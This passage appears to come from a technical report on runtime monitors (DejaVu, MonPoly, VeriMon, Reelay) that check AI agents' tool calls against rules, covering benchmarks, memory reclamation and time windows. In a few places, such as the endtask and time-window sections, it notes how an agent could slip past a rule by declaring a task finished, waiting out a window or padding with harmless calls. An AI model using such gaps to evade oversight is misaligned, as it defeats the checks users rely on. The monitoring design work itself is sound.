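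| FILE | 11,004 | 61.1 s | 5.6 ms | 2.8 s | 0.25 ms |
| FILE | 110,004 | 7,348.7 s | 67 ms | 6.3 s | 0.057 ms |
| FILE | 1,100,004 | Not finished in 16 hours | – | 30.3 s | 0.028 ms |
| FIFO | 5,051 | 158.3 s | 31 ms | 195.4 s | 39 ms |
| FIFO | 10,101 | 1,140.0 s | 113 ms | Error | – |

DejaVu's average time per event falls as the logs get longer, probably because a fixed start-up time of almost three seconds is spread over more events. The differences in running time between the ACCESS logs give a better estimate because they leave out this fixed time. Each additional event took about 30 microseconds between the first and second logs and about 31 between the second and third, so the time per event hardly changed while the number of stored values grew 100-fold. MonPoly's time per event grew about 300-fold, which suggests that it went through all stored rows at each event.

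On the longest ACCESS log, DejaVu was about 1,590 times as fast as MonPoly. Havelund and colleagues claim a factor of up to 3,000 in their text, but no pair of completed runs in their table supports this. On the longest FILE log, MonPoly did not finish within the 16-hour limit, so DejaVu was at least 1,900 times as fast. They also translated the properties one to one into MonPoly's language, so the results do not show how much rewriting the properties for MonPoly would have helped.

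They conclude that additional bits have no substantial effect on ACCESS and FILE. On the longest ACCESS log, however, the time rose from 36.8 seconds with 20 bits to 61.9 with 40 and 88.8 with 60. This 2.4-fold increase is small compared with the advantage over MonPoly, but it is a reason not to use 60 bits for a session that needs 20.

DejaVu loses this advantage for FIFO. It was slower than MonPoly on the shorter log, and with 40 bits per variable it ran out of memory on a machine with 32 GB. On the longer log it failed even with 20 bits, because of an array error in JavaBDD, its BDD library. Havelund and colleagues attribute these problems to the condition on the order of items. Separate blocks of bits also work badly for this condition, and each unneeded bit adds one node per item. The finished graph for 5,000 items would still fit into a few megabytes, so intermediate results probably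 took up most of the memory.

### Later comparisons

*Reelay* (Ulus, 2026) compares DejaVu with a newer monitor, also called Reelay, that uses the same algorithm for rules without time limits. Reelay is written in C++ and uses a different BDD library, CUDD, while DejaVu is written in Scala. Each log in the comparison had about a million events.

| Property | DejaVu, per event | Reelay, per event |
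|---|---|---|
| Access | 19.5 µs | 15.1 µs |
| Commands | 3.8 µs | 1.0 µs |
| FileOps | 13.4 µs | 9.6 µs |
| LocksBasic | 11.9 µs | 4.2 µs |
| LocksDataraces | 9.2 µs | 5.9 µs |
| LocksDeadlocks | 36.6 µs | 4.0 µs |

Reelay was between 1.3 and 9 times as fast as DejaVu, and Ulus suggests that the programming language and the library may explain the difference. The largest gap is for LocksDeadlocks, a rule with four variables, two for threads and two for locks. Both monitors handle more than 25,000 events per second on average, far more than an agent produces. The averages do not show how long the slowest event took, which matters if a tool call has to wait for the verdict.

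DejaVu did much worse in a test by Zingg, Krstić and colleagues, in *Verified First-Order Monitoring with Recursive Rules*. They compared it with VeriMon, which, like MonPoly, stores tables. Their formula "Once" checks whether a pair (x,y) has occurred before, much like the approval rule without its time limit. "Spawn" uses a recursive rule to check whether one process started another, directly or through other processes. Each run had a limit of 120 seconds.

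| Events | Once, VeriMon | Once, DejaVu | Spawn, VeriMon | Spawn, DejaVu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.0 s | 1.3 s | 14.0 s | 3.4 s |
| 800 | 0.0 s | 1.5 s | 64.8 s | 8.2 s |
| 4,000 | 0.2 s | 41.3 s | Over 120 s | Over 120 s |
| 8,000 | 0.4 s | Over 120 s | Over 120 s | Over 120 s |

For "Once" and 4,000 events, DejaVu took about 10 milliseconds per event, roughly 300 times as long as on the longest ACCESS log. Each pair in this test links a process to one it started. If the bits come in separate blocks, the BDD needs a different branch for nearly every parent process, whereas the two conditions in ACCESS are independent. This probably explains part of the difference, though Zingg and colleagues do not investigate the cause. VeriMon is slow in "Spawn" because it reprocesses all stored pairs at each event.

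Table-based monitors have also become faster since 2017. Basin, Dardinier and colleagues, in *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic*, tested an improved VeriMon on a rule that joins three kinds of events within a time window. At 1,000 events per second of log time, VeriMon took 2.5 seconds and MonPoly took 38. At 2,000, VeriMon took 5.9 seconds and MonPoly exceeded the 60-second limit. MonPoly was faster on another formula, which counts and ranks values. None of these later studies reused the 2017 logs, so the factor of 1,590 applies to MonPoly as it was then and to rules that suit BDDs well.

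## Discarding values that can no longer affect a verdict

In its basic form, DejaVu keeps every value in its hash table, even the names of files that the agent closed long ago. *Efficient runtime verification of first-order temporal properties* addresses how to recognize during the session which past values the monitor no longer needs. *BDDs on the run*, by Havelund and Peled, describes a solution called data reclamation. This technique examines only the stored BDDs, so it needs neither user hints nor a separate analysis of the formula.

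### Values that resemble unseen ones

Suppose a user can approve sharing a file with a recipient and later revoke the approval. The monitor stores the valid approvals, which are the pairs (f,r) that satisfy ¬revoke(f,r) S approve(f,r). At the moment these are (report, ana), (report, ben) and (budget, ana). If the user now revokes the approval to share the budget with Ana, no stored pair contains the budget, just as none contains a file that has never appeared in the session. The monitor can no longer distinguish the budget from such a file, so it can discard the budget. It must keep Ana because the approval to share the report with her is still valid.

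Havelund and Peled call two values analogous for a variable x in a stored set A if replacing one with the other as the value of x never changes whether a combination is in A. If x is the only variable, this means that both values are in A or neither is. The monitor can reclaim a value if it is analogous to the unseen values in every stored set.

This is safe because the monitor computes its next sets from only the new event and the stored sets. If every stored set treats the budget like an unseen file, the monitor's later verdicts will be the same as if the budget had never appeared. If the budget appears again, the monitor gives it a new bit string. Every stored set treats the new string like an unseen file's, which is how it treated the old one.

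A monitor can safely forget a value only if that value is analogous to values it hasn't seen. Under the recipient rule, all listed recipients are analogous to one another, but the monitor can't forget any of them, because it would then treat the forgotten recipient as unlisted.

Under this condition, the monitor can also keep values that can no longer affect a verdict. Suppose an administrator can permanently lift the file rule, so that it becomes ∀f (write(f) → (P lifted ∨ (¬close(f) S open(f)))). After the event "lifted", the rule can never fail again. But the open files still differ from unseen ones in the stored set, so the monitor keeps them until the agent closes them.

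Discarding a value can change the verdict of a rule that quantifies only over values seen so far. In the rule "some known address has never been listed", for example, Eve's address can make the formula true even though no lookup ever returned it. To keep the verdict correct, the monitor would also have to store the set of all addresses that have appeared, and then it could never discard any address. For the file rule, the restriction to seen values makes no difference, because the rule can fail only for the file in the current event. The DejaVu documentation by Caltech states that reuse depends on the form of the formula, but it does not list the forms.

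### Finding all of them at once

The monitor does not have to compare values one by one. Let ψ be a part of the rule with the free variables x, y and z, each with k bits, and let pre(ψ) be its stored BDD. The following formula gives a BDD for all strings of x that behave like 11…1, the string reserved for unseen values:

I(ψ,x) = ∀y₀ … ∀yₖ₋₁ ∀z₀ … ∀zₖ₋₁ (pre(ψ)[x₀=1, …, xₖ₋₁=1] ↔ pre(ψ))

The expression in square brackets replaces x with the reserved string. The symbol ↔ means "has the same truth value as", so the part in parentheses is true where replacing the string of x with the reserved string leaves the truth value unchanged. The quantifiers require this for every combination of y and z. To evaluate ∀y₀, the monitor removes the bit as it does for ∃, but joins the two copies of the BDD with "and" instead of "or".

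A string is available for a new value if it passes this test for every part of the rule that contains x and is not the reserved string itself:

avail(x) = I(ψ₁,x) ∧ … ∧ I(ψₘ,x) ∧ ¬(x₀ ∧ … ∧ xₖ₋₁)

Strings that the monitor has never assigned also pass the test, so avail(x) contains both fresh and reclaimed strings. When a new value appears, a SAT solver (a program that looks for an assignment that makes a Boolean formula true) picks one string from avail(x). The monitor then removes that string from the set.

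Finally, the monitor has to delete the forgotten values from the hash table. The table maps values to strings, but here the monitor has to find the value for a given string. Havelund and Peled suggest a binary tree that branches on each bit of the string and stores the value at the end of the path. With 20 bits, it would take 20 steps to find a value. Their implementation instead goes through the whole hash table and removes every value whose string is now available.

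### Nine events with two bits

*BDDs on the run* illustrates the method with a version of the file rule in which each write also has a content d:

∀f ((∃d write(f,d)) → (¬close(f) S open(f)))

Each variable has two bits. Since 11 is reserved, the monitor can give strings to three files at a time.

| Event | String of the file | Strings of the open files | Available strings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
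| Start | – | none | 00, 01, 10 |
| 1: open(f1) | 10 | 10 | 00, 01 |
| 2: open(f2) | 01 | 01, 10 | 00 |
| 3: open(f3) | 00 | 00, 01, 10 | none |
| 4: close(f1) | 10 | 00, 01 | none |
| 5: close(f2) | 01 | 00 | none |
| 6: close(f3) | 00 | none | none |
| 7: open(f1) | 10 | 10 | none |
| 8: open(f4) | 01, reused | 01, 10 | 00 |
| 9: write(f4, 2) | 01 | 01, 10 | 00 |

After event 6, all files are closed, but the monitor has not yet searched for strings to reclaim, so none are available. Event 7 does not need one because f1 is still in the hash table with its old string.

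Event 8 opens a file that has no string, which starts a reclamation pass. The stored set of open files contains only 10, so its BDD represents b₁ ∧ ¬b₀. This expression is false when both bits are 1, so the formula I is true wherever the expression is false, namely for 00, 01 and 11. Excluding the reserved string 11 leaves 00 and 01. The monitor deletes f2 and f3 from the hash table and gives f4 the string 01, which f2 had used. At event 9, this string is in the set of open files, and the rule holds.

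The monitor must update the hash table, or it could miss violations. Suppose the ninth event were instead a write to f2, which the agent closed at event 5. Because f2 is no longer in the table, it gets the string 00. That string is not in the set of open files, so the monitor correctly reports a violation. If the table still mapped f2 to 01, the monitor would treat f2 as f4 and allow the write.

The monitor assigns the content 2 its own two-bit string for d. No temporal part of the rule contains d, so the monitor needs this string only while it processes the write. An agent can therefore write any number of different contents without filling the table for d.

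### How much space remains necessary

Havelund and Peled state that if at most N files are open at any time, the monitor for the file rule then needs space for only N files, not for every file ever opened.

In practice, the monitor should have room for one more value than it has to remember. Suppose there are three usable strings, and the open files f1, f2 and f3 take all of them. If the agent writes to an unopened file f5, the algorithm needs a string for f5 before it can evaluate the rule, so the monitor runs out of strings just when it should report a violation. With k bits there are 2ᵏ − 1 usable strings, so 2ᵏ − 1 should be at least N + 1.

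Computing the formula for I can take a lot of work. For a set with three variables of 20 bits each, the monitor must remove 40 bits, and each removal combines two copies of a BDD. The monitor then goes through the hash table. Havelund and Peled therefore recommend running a pass only at intervals, or when strings are running out. They give no running times for a pass.

If the monitor waits until no string is left, the number of bits determines both the size of the hash table and the number of passes. Suppose an agent opens 5,000 different files in a session, with 50 others already open each time.

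| Bits for file names | Most names in the hash table | Passes during the session |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 380 |
| 7 | 127 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 5 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 0 |

With DejaVu's default of 20 bits, the session ends long before the bit strings run out, so the monitor never reclaims any. A user who wants a small table has to choose fewer bits or run reclamation passes at intervals. Ten bits seem a good compromise here. A table of 100-character names would then take about 100 kB, and each pass would free 973 bit strings. Six bits would be risky, because the monitor fails if more than 63 files are open at once.

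### Which of the four rules benefit

Under the recipient rule, reclamation frees very little. A listed recipient stays in the set for P listed(r) for the rest of the session, while an unseen one is not in it, so the two never become analogous. The monitor can discard only addresses that no lookup has returned, such as Eve's. In a session with many lookups, it eventually runs out of strings, and a reclamation pass frees none. Any exact monitor has this limit, because it cannot discard listed recipients.

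If the approval rule has no time limit, every approved pair stays in the set, so the monitor keeps the pair's file and recipient. With a 24-hour limit, a file would become analogous to an unseen one after its last approval expires, but *BDDs on the run* leaves time limits to future work.

The order rule in its original form also keeps the monitor from reclaiming memory. A request that the agent has answered remains in the set for P request(x), so the monitor can never treat it like a request that has not arrived. The rewritten version deletes the stored entries for x as soon as the agent answers x. Once the agent has answered a request and all earlier ones, no stored pair contains that request, and the monitor can discard it. The companion condition that each request arrives at most once still requires the monitor to store every identifier, so a user who wants to save memory has to drop that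 condition or enforce it elsewhere, for instance by numbering the requests.

The BDD of pairs for the order rule stays small only while the bit strings follow the order of arrival. Reclamation can break that order by giving a new request a reused string. This hardly matters for ten waiting requests, but for thousands the growth in the BDD can use more memory than the shorter hash table saves.

### Tables and per-object monitors

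Table-based monitors such as MonPoly get much of this effect without a separate reclamation method like DejaVu's, because they store values directly in table rows and keep no permanent list of them. Under the file rule, when the agent closes a file, the update for S deletes the row containing the file's name, and the table no longer refers to that name.

JavaMOP, a monitoring tool for Java programs, creates a small monitor for each combination of objects, and each monitor follows only the events that concern its own objects. One of its rules forbids a program from changing a collection and then continuing to use an iterator (an object that steps through the collection's elements) created before the change. For this rule, every pair of a collection and one of its iterators gets a monitor. An older version of JavaMOP discarded this monitor only after Java's garbage collector had removed both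 objects. Collections usually exist much longer than their iterators, so the program accumulated monitors that could no longer report a violation because their iterators were gone.

In *Garbage Collection for Monitoring Parametric Properties* (2011), Jin, Meredith and colleagues solve this by computing from the rule which events must still happen before a violation. If any object in those events no longer exists, the violation is impossible.

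| Last event | What a violation still requires | Objects that must exist |
|---|---|---|
| The program creates the iterator | A change and then a use | Both |
| The program changes the collection | A use | The iterator |
| The program uses the iterator | A change and then another use | Both |

If the iterator is gone, the small monitor is useless in all three cases. Jin and colleagues' system, RV, checks for missing objects only when it accesses a lookup table anyway. It marks the useless monitors and removes them from each table at a later access. They delay removal because removing monitors immediately almost always takes more time than it saves.

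They measured peak memory and added running time on a set of standard Java programs. The results below are for the four programs where monitoring was most demanding or used the most memory. The rule for h2 is a variant that covers iterators over maps, which are tables of keys and values.

| Program | Memory without monitoring | With JavaMOP | With RV | Added time, JavaMOP | Added time, RV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
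| bloat | 4.9 MB | 146.8 MB | 79.0 MB | 569% | 251% |
| avrora | 4.7 MB | 136.2 MB | 15.8 MB | 311% | 118% |
| pmd | 18.0 MB | 146.3 MB | 86.4 MB | 162% | 123% |
| h2 | 265.0 MB | 688.3 MB | 268.2 MB | 21% | 6% |

The memory added by monitoring fell from 423 MB to 3 MB for h2, but only by about half for bloat. The bloat run created 1.9 million small monitors, of which RV marked 1.8 million as useless and Java removed 1.6 million. No more than 19,605 iterators existed at once, so many useless monitors were probably still in memory at the peak. Tracematches, an older tool with a more precise test for useless monitors, needed only 7.7 MB for bloat but made the program 192 times slower.

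Part of RV's advantage over JavaMOP must come from improvements other than garbage collection, such as its data structures. Another rule in the experiment concerns a single iterator, so the old and new methods can discard its monitor at the same moment. For this rule, RV still reduced the added time for bloat from 448% to 116% and the peak memory from 19.3 MB to 13.2 MB.

JavaMOP's approach works because Java can guarantee that a program will never again use a deleted object. Nothing guarantees this for a file name or an address, since an agent can write the same string at any time. *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation* (Shen, Yaseen and colleagues, 2025) describes PyMOP, a tool for Python programs. PyMOP also removes small monitors, but one of its rules has to store file names. This rule detects programs that check their access rights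 to a file and then open it, because an attacker could replace the file in between. It adds each checked name to a set and never removes one, so the set grows however well PyMOP manages its monitors.

### Giving a value an end of life

If nothing in the system guarantees that a value will not occur again, the rule can specify an event after which the monitor stops tracking it. Reger (2017), in *A Story of Parametric Trace Slicing, Garbage and Static Analysis*, proposes this for Java objects. An analysis of the program code would find the points after which an object can no longer occur and insert the event there. Reger's example is a method that opens a file, writes to it and returns without closing it. An event at the end of the method would let the monitor free its memory early and report the missing "close" immediately, instead of waiting for the garbage collector or the end of the program.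 Reger had not implemented the proposal.

For an agent, the rule's author has to choose the end. The recipient rule allows at least four choices, and each replaces the condition P listed(r):

| End of life | New condition for send(r) | What the rule now means |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation | ¬removed(r) S listed(r) | A listed recipient is permitted until someone removes them |
| End of task | ¬endtask S listed(r) | The lookup must belong to the current task |
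| Single use | ⊖(¬send(r) S listed(r)) | Each mail needs a new lookup |
| Expiry | P[0,24h] listed(r) | The lookup must be at most 24 hours old |

The new event has to occur in the formula. Adding removed(ana) to the trace does not affect P listed(r), so the monitor would keep Ana.

The memory each version saves depends on the session. Suppose an agent works on 200 tasks, and in each one it looks up 50 new recipients and mails five of them. Under the original rule, the monitor must store all 10,000 recipients. With single use, it can discard the 1,000 the agent has mailed, but the other 9,000 remain. Ending permissions with the task leaves at most 50. The formula ¬endtask has no variable, so one endtask event empties the whole set, and the next reclamation pass frees all the strings. However, the agent then has to repeat a lookup to mail the same person in a later task.

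If tasks overlap and share a single "endtask" event, finishing one task would cancel the permissions of all the others. The events therefore need a task identifier t, and the rule becomes ∀r ∀t (send(r,t) → (¬endtask(t) S listed(r,t))). The monitor stores pairs of recipients and tasks, and can discard a recipient when the last task that listed them ends.

Giving remembered values an end of life makes a permission stricter but a prohibition weaker. Suppose an agent must never write to a file it has deleted. If this prohibition ends with the task, the monitor can forget the deleted files, but the agent may write to them in the next task. A mistaken "endtask" event causes a false alarm and an unnecessary lookup under the recipient rule, but it lets a forbidden write pass under the deletion rule. If the agent can declare a task finished, it can lift the prohibition at any time, so the event should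 come from the user or from the program that assigns the tasks.

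## How time windows limit memory, and when they do not

A time window lets the monitor discard a stored value once enough time has passed, without waiting for a particular event. Under the approval rule, it can discard an approval after 24 hours. How much memory this saves depends mostly on how many events occur in those 24 hours.

### One timestamp per combination

A metric operator is a temporal operator with a time interval attached. If τᵢ is the clock time of event i, the definitions of Basin and colleagues come to the following:

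- φ S[a,b] ψ holds at event i if ψ held at some event j ≤ i with a ≤ τᵢ − τⱼ ≤ b, and φ held at every event after j up to and including i.
- P[a,b] ψ is short for "true S[a,b] ψ".

For P[0,b], the monitor needs only the time of the latest occurrence for each combination of values. Older occurrences are useless, because whenever one of them is still inside the window, the latest one is too. At each event, the monitor first removes the rows that have expired or that the event renews. It then adds a row with the current time for each combination in the event, and finally looks up whatever the rule asks about. For the approval rule, this could go as follows:

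| Time | Event | Stored approvals afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 09:10 | approve(budget, ana) | (budget, ana): Mon 09:10 | holds |
| Mon 15:00 | approve(report, ben) | (budget, ana): Mon 09:10; (report, ben): Mon 15:00 | holds |
| Mon 17:00 | approve(budget, ana) | (budget, ana): Mon 17:00; (report, ben): Mon 15:00 | holds |
| Tue 10:00 | share(budget, ana) | unchanged | holds, the approval is 17 hours old |
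| Tue 15:30 | share(report, ben) | (budget, ana): Mon 17:00 | violated, the approval has expired |

The 2008 algorithm by Basin and colleagues stored each row's age instead of its timestamp. Ages keep changing, so the monitor has to update every row at every event, while a timestamp stays the same until the row is renewed. If the monitor also keeps the rows in timestamp order and moves each renewed row to the end, the expired rows are always at the front. Each row expires at most once, so the monitor deletes on average no more than one row for each row it inserts, however long the window is.

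The latest timestamp is also enough for S if the lower limit is zero. Suppose a user can revoke approvals, so the condition becomes ¬revoke(f,r) S[0,24h] approve(f,r). If nobody has revoked the approval since an older "approve", nobody has revoked it since the latest one either. The monitor therefore keeps one timestamp per (f,r) pair and deletes the row when a revocation arrives.

### Windows with a lower limit

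Suppose an agent must announce each payment at least one hour and at most 24 hours in advance:

∀p (pay(p) → P[1h,24h] announce(p))

The agent announces a payment to the same payee at 09:00 and again at 10:30. At 10:45, only the 09:00 announcement is old enough to count. By 09:30 the next day it has expired, and only the 10:30 announcement counts. A monitor would therefore reject a valid payment at 10:45 if it kept only the latest time, or the next morning if it kept only the earliest. Once both announcements are more than an hour old, the monitor needs to keep only the later one.

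*Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic using Sequential Networks* (Ulus, 2019) handles time windows by marking future times in advance. When ψ holds at time k, the monitor marks the whole interval from k + a to k + b as true. When a later time arrives, the monitor only checks whether that time is marked, and it deletes marks that lie in the past. The monitor could instead store every announcement from the last 24 hours, but Ulus points out that this becomes slow when the window contains many events. Writing the window as a chain of ⊖ operators is worse, because a 24-hour window with one step per second would need 86,400 of them.

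The announcement at 09:00 marks the time from 10:00 on Monday to 09:00 on Tuesday, and the one at 10:30 marks the time from 11:30 on Monday to 10:30 on Tuesday. These intervals overlap, so the monitor stores them as one interval from 10:00 on Monday to 10:30 on Tuesday. For S, the monitor also deletes a value's marks when φ fails for that value.

Marks can take far less space than a list of timestamps. A separate interval arises only if more than b − a passes between two consecutive occurrences, and every occurrence that still matters lies within the last b time units, so each combination of values has fewer than b/(b − a) + 1 intervals. That is at most two for [1h,24h] and at most 24 for the narrow window [23h,24h]. If the agent repeats the announcement every minute, the intervals merge into one, while a list for a 24-hour history would contain about 1,440 timestamps. In *Multi-Property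 Temporal Logic Monitoring*, which deals with rules without variables, Demir and Ulus (2026) also note that the limits of the window bound the number of intervals, and that typical traces rarely come close to the worst case.

Some rules have only a lower limit, such as the rule against temporary accounts more than an hour old, which uses ¬delete(a) S(1h,∞) create(a). For these rules, the monitor should keep the earliest time, because it passes the limit first. Basin and colleagues (2008) stop counting a row's age once it reaches the lower limit, since a greater age makes no difference. This keeps the stored ages small but doesn't remove any rows, so overdue accounts stay in the table.

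### The sliding window in VeriMon

The verified monitor VeriMon originally kept a separate table for each timestamp in the window. At every event, it removed the tables that were too old, joined each remaining table with the current values of φ, and added the new values of ψ. It then took the union of all tables inside the window. With one event every three seconds, a 24-hour window contains about 28,800 tables, and VeriMon would have processed all of them at every event.

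In 2020, Basin and colleagues replaced this method with a sliding-window algorithm, which reuses most of the previous result because consecutive windows overlap. The new version keeps the tables in two lists, one for those still too recent and one for those inside the window. It never changes a table after storing it. Two additional maps record what has happened to each combination of values since:

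- The run map gives the earliest time at which ψ held for the combination such that φ has held ever since.
- The window map gives the latest time inside the window at which ψ held, for each combination that currently satisfies the whole formula.

In their example, with the event names changed, the formula active(x) S[2,4] start(x) holds if x started between two and four time units ago and has been active at every step since. Several events can happen at the same step.

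| Time | Events | Run map | Window map | Formula holds for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b and c start | a: 1, b: 1, c: 1 | empty | none |
| 2 | b and c are active | b: 1, c: 1 | empty | none |
| 3 | b and c are active; a and b start | a: 3, b: 1, c: 1 | b: 1, c: 1 | b, c |
| 7 | a is active | a: 3 | a: 3 | a |

At time 2, a is not active, so VeriMon removes it from the run map but leaves it in the stored table for time 1. This table becomes old enough to enter the window at time 3. According to the run map, only b and c have been active without a break since time 1, so VeriMon copies just those two to the window map. At time 7, the table for time 1 is too old, and the table for time 3, which contains a and b, enters the window. Since b is not active, VeriMon removes it from both maps.

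The keys of the window map are the result, so VeriMon no longer has to form a union. Each table enters the window once and leaves it once. VeriMon still has to compare the maps with the current values of φ, but each combination appears in a map only once, however often ψ has held for it. The lists contain repetitions, so if a user approves the same pair 28,800 times within the window, they hold 28,800 rows for it, while the window map holds one.

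Basin and colleagues tested the algorithm on a rule that joins a current event with one from the last 30 time units and one from the next 30. The logs covered 60 time units and contained random values.

| Events per time unit | Original VeriMon | Improved VeriMon | MonPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.0 s, 12 MB | 0.2 s, 12 MB | 0.1 s, 6 MB |
| 200 | 50.1 s, 49 MB | 0.7 s, 19 MB | 0.4 s, 9 MB |
| 1,000 | Stack overflow | 5.2 s, 58 MB | 11.6 s, 18 MB |
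| 2,000 | Stack overflow | 11.9 s, 107 MB | Over 60 s |
| 4,000 | Stack overflow | 22.8 s, 206 MB | Over 60 s |

At 200 events per time unit, the improved version was about 70 times as fast as the original. It also has a better method for joining several tables, which may account for part of the difference. MonPoly was slightly faster at low rates and used less memory whenever it finished.

### Event rate times window length

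The window in this experiment always had the same length, yet the memory of the improved VeriMon nearly doubled each time the event rate doubled from 1,000 upwards. Memory grew because a window of length b contains up to about R · b events if at most R events arrive per unit of time. For P[0,b] applied to a single event such as approve(f,r), each event adds at most one row, so the table has at most about R · b rows, and fewer if combinations repeat.

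For an agent that makes 20 tool calls a minute, with one event per call, the numbers are as follows:

| Window | Calls in a full window | Share of a 30-hour session | Share of a one-week session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,200 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 8 hours | 9,600 | 27% | 5% |
| 24 hours | 28,800 | 80% | 14% |
| None | 36,000 in 30 hours, 201,600 in a week | 100% | 100% |

In a 30-hour session, a 24-hour window reduces the largest possible table by only a fifth, and in an eight-hour session it does not reduce it at all. The window helps more in longer sessions, because the limit stays at 28,800 rows even after a week or a year. Even the full table is small. With two 64-bit identifiers and a 64-bit timestamp per row, 28,800 rows take 0.7 MB. A real monitor needs more memory than this. Between the two highest rates in the VeriMon experiment, each additional event in the log added about 0.8 kB,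 which would come to 24 MB for 28,800 events. The two windows of that rule together were as long as the log, so the experiment does not show memory levelling off in a longer session.

The lower bound for the approval rule implies that no exact monitor can avoid this dependence on the event rate. Basin and colleagues note that memory can be independent of the event rate only for rules without variables. For example, to check the rule "there was some approval in the last 24 hours", a monitor needs to store only one timestamp, whatever the event rate.

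If a rule combines values from different events, the table can grow with a power of R · b. An example is the attachment rule with one-hour windows:

∀f ∀r (attach(f,r) → ⊖(P[0,1h] read(f) ∧ P[0,1h] listed(r)))

In the worst case, half of the 1,200 calls in an hour each read a different file, and the other half each look up a different recipient. Written this way, the rule makes a table-based monitor store 600 × 600 = 360,000 pairs. With 24-hour windows, it would store 14,400 × 14,400, or about 207 million, so a window 24 times as long needs 576 times as many rows. Moving ⊖ inwards, as in the version without windows, reduces the stored rows to 1,200 for one-hour windows and 28,800 for 24-hour windows.

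A window limits only the operator it belongs to. Suppose a share needs approval within the last 24 hours from someone who had been named a manager at any earlier time:

∀f (share(f) → ∃m P[0,24h] (approve(m,f) ∧ P manager(m)))

The table of approvals has a limit, but the table of managers grows for the whole session. If the inner operator also had a 24-hour window, the rule could depend on an appointment made almost 48 hours earlier. The monitor would still keep each table's rows for only 24 hours, because it checks whether the approver is a manager when the approval arrives and stores only the result. With windows into the future, however, the waiting times add up.

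### Bursts and equal timestamps

The limit on memory depends on the largest number of events in any single window, counted after translation, so an average rate can be misleading. If each of the 20 calls a minute is a lookup that returns 500 new addresses, the translation produces 10,000 events a minute, and a one-hour window covers 600,000 events instead of 1,200. Starting 50 subagents that work at the same speed has a similar effect if one monitor watches them all.

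A burst also increases the time per event when its rows expire. Suppose an agent imports 50,000 contacts at 09:00 and the window is one hour. All 50,000 rows expire at the first event after 10:00, and deleting them at ten million rows per second adds five milliseconds to that event. To spread out the work, the monitor can delete a few expired rows at each event, provided that every lookup also checks the row's timestamp. VeriMon similarly removes outdated entries from its run map only at certain points. If no event arrives after 10:00, the rows stay in memory because nothing prompts the monitor to delete them.

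With a clock that counts whole seconds, many events can have the same timestamp. A one-hour window then contains at most 3,601 different timestamps but any number of events. MonPoly and VeriMon accept equal timestamps and order events by their position in the trace, so a share followed by its approval in the same second still violates the approval rule. The space theorem's condition on equal timestamps does not affect this rule, which looks only at the past.

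Reelay, the monitor that Ulus compares with DejaVu, requires each timestamp to be later than the one before, so a user whose coarse clock gives the two events the same timestamp has to change the trace first. Setting the timestamps a millisecond apart preserves the order of the events. If the user merges the events into one step instead, their order is lost, and the approval would count as already given when the agent shares the file.

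### Windows counted in events

A window can also cover a number of events instead of a length of time. In its discrete-time mode, Reelay ignores clock times and counts each message as one step. If the approval rule's window covers the last 1,000 events, the table never has more than 1,000 rows, however fast the agent works.

The drawback is that the rule's meaning depends on how busy the agent is. At 20 events a minute, 1,000 events take 50 minutes. If the agent reads 1,000 files in two minutes, an approval lapses within that time. If it waits all night for a reply, an approval from the previous evening is still valid in the morning. Unrelated events count too, so a translation that starts recording tool results as separate events halves how long every approval lasts.

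Steps correspond to clock time only if the trace has a message for every clock tick, even when nothing happens. With one-second ticks, that is 86,400 messages a day, three times the 28,800 calls. Reelay's dense-time mode avoids this by reading a timestamp from each message.

### How a window changes verdicts

Adding a time window to a rule changes what the rule means. Suppose that at 10:00 on Monday the user approves sharing the budget with Ana, and the agent shares it at 11:00 on Tuesday. This is allowed if the rule has no window, but a 24-hour window makes it a violation, even though the user has not changed their mind. The monitor has also deleted the approval's row by then, so it cannot tell the user whether the approval expired or never existed. To report the difference, it would have to keep old approvals for longer than the rule requires.

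A shorter window saves memory but makes the user approve more often. If an agent shares the same file with the same person every two hours for 30 hours, starting right after the first approval, a 24-hour window requires two approvals and a one-hour window requires 15. The one-hour window reduces the largest possible table from 28,800 rows to 1,200, or from 0.7 MB to 29 kB at 24 bytes per row. For a single agent, that saving is hardly worth 13 more interruptions. The window should therefore last as long as an approval ought to remain valid, and memory should affect the choice only at much higher event rates.

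A window weakens a prohibition, as does anything else that makes it expire. The agent can mail a blocked address after waiting a day if the rule covers only the last 24 hours, or after making 1,000 harmless calls if it covers only the last 1,000 events.

The verdicts also depend on correct clock times. According to Caltech's documentation, DejaVu reads times only from log files whose names contain ".timed." and otherwise treats every time as 0. Every earlier approval then counts as 0 seconds old and never lapses. This could easily happen with agent traces that lack clock times, like those in the attack benchmarks that Kekatos and colleagues examined.

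### Elapsed times as BDD bits

DejaVu originally did not support time limits. *First-Order Timed Runtime Verification Using BDDs* (Havelund and Peled, 2020) adds them by storing elapsed times in the same BDDs as the values. For the approval rule, each stored combination has bits for the file and the recipient, plus bits for the time since the approval. When an event arrives, the monitor adds the time since the previous event to all stored elapsed times and drops those beyond the limit.

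Elapsed times need a maximum, because a BDD has a fixed number of bits. Let δ be the limit in the rule and Δ the time since the previous event. If Δ is greater than δ, the monitor adds δ + 1 instead, which is enough to push every stored time past the limit. For example, suppose the limit is 24 hours, the unit is one hour, and the next event comes 72 hours after an approval was 20 hours old. The monitor adds 25 instead of 72 and gets 45, which is over 24, so the approval has expired. The largest possible sum is 2δ + 1, which is 49 in this example and fits into six bits. If the unit is one second, the largest sum is 172,801, which needs 18 bits.

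DejaVu's rule language has operators for "at most d time units ago" and "more than d time units ago", but none for a window with both limits. Joining the two with "and" is not equivalent, because a different event can satisfy each one. If an agent announced a payment 25 hours ago and again ten minutes ago, the first announcement is more than an hour old and the second is at most 24 hours old, so both conditions hold. But the payment rule requires a single announcement between one and 24 hours old, and there is none.

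The additional bits for elapsed time can destroy the regularity that keeps BDDs small. Without times, the set of 10,000 consecutively numbered recipients needs only ten nodes. If lookups listed the recipients at different times, the BDD also has to record which elapsed time belongs to which recipient. If the recipient bits come before the time bits, the BDD needs at least one node for every distinct elapsed time. A longer window allows more distinct elapsed times, and every event that advances the clock changes all of them.

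### DejaVu and Reelay on timed rules

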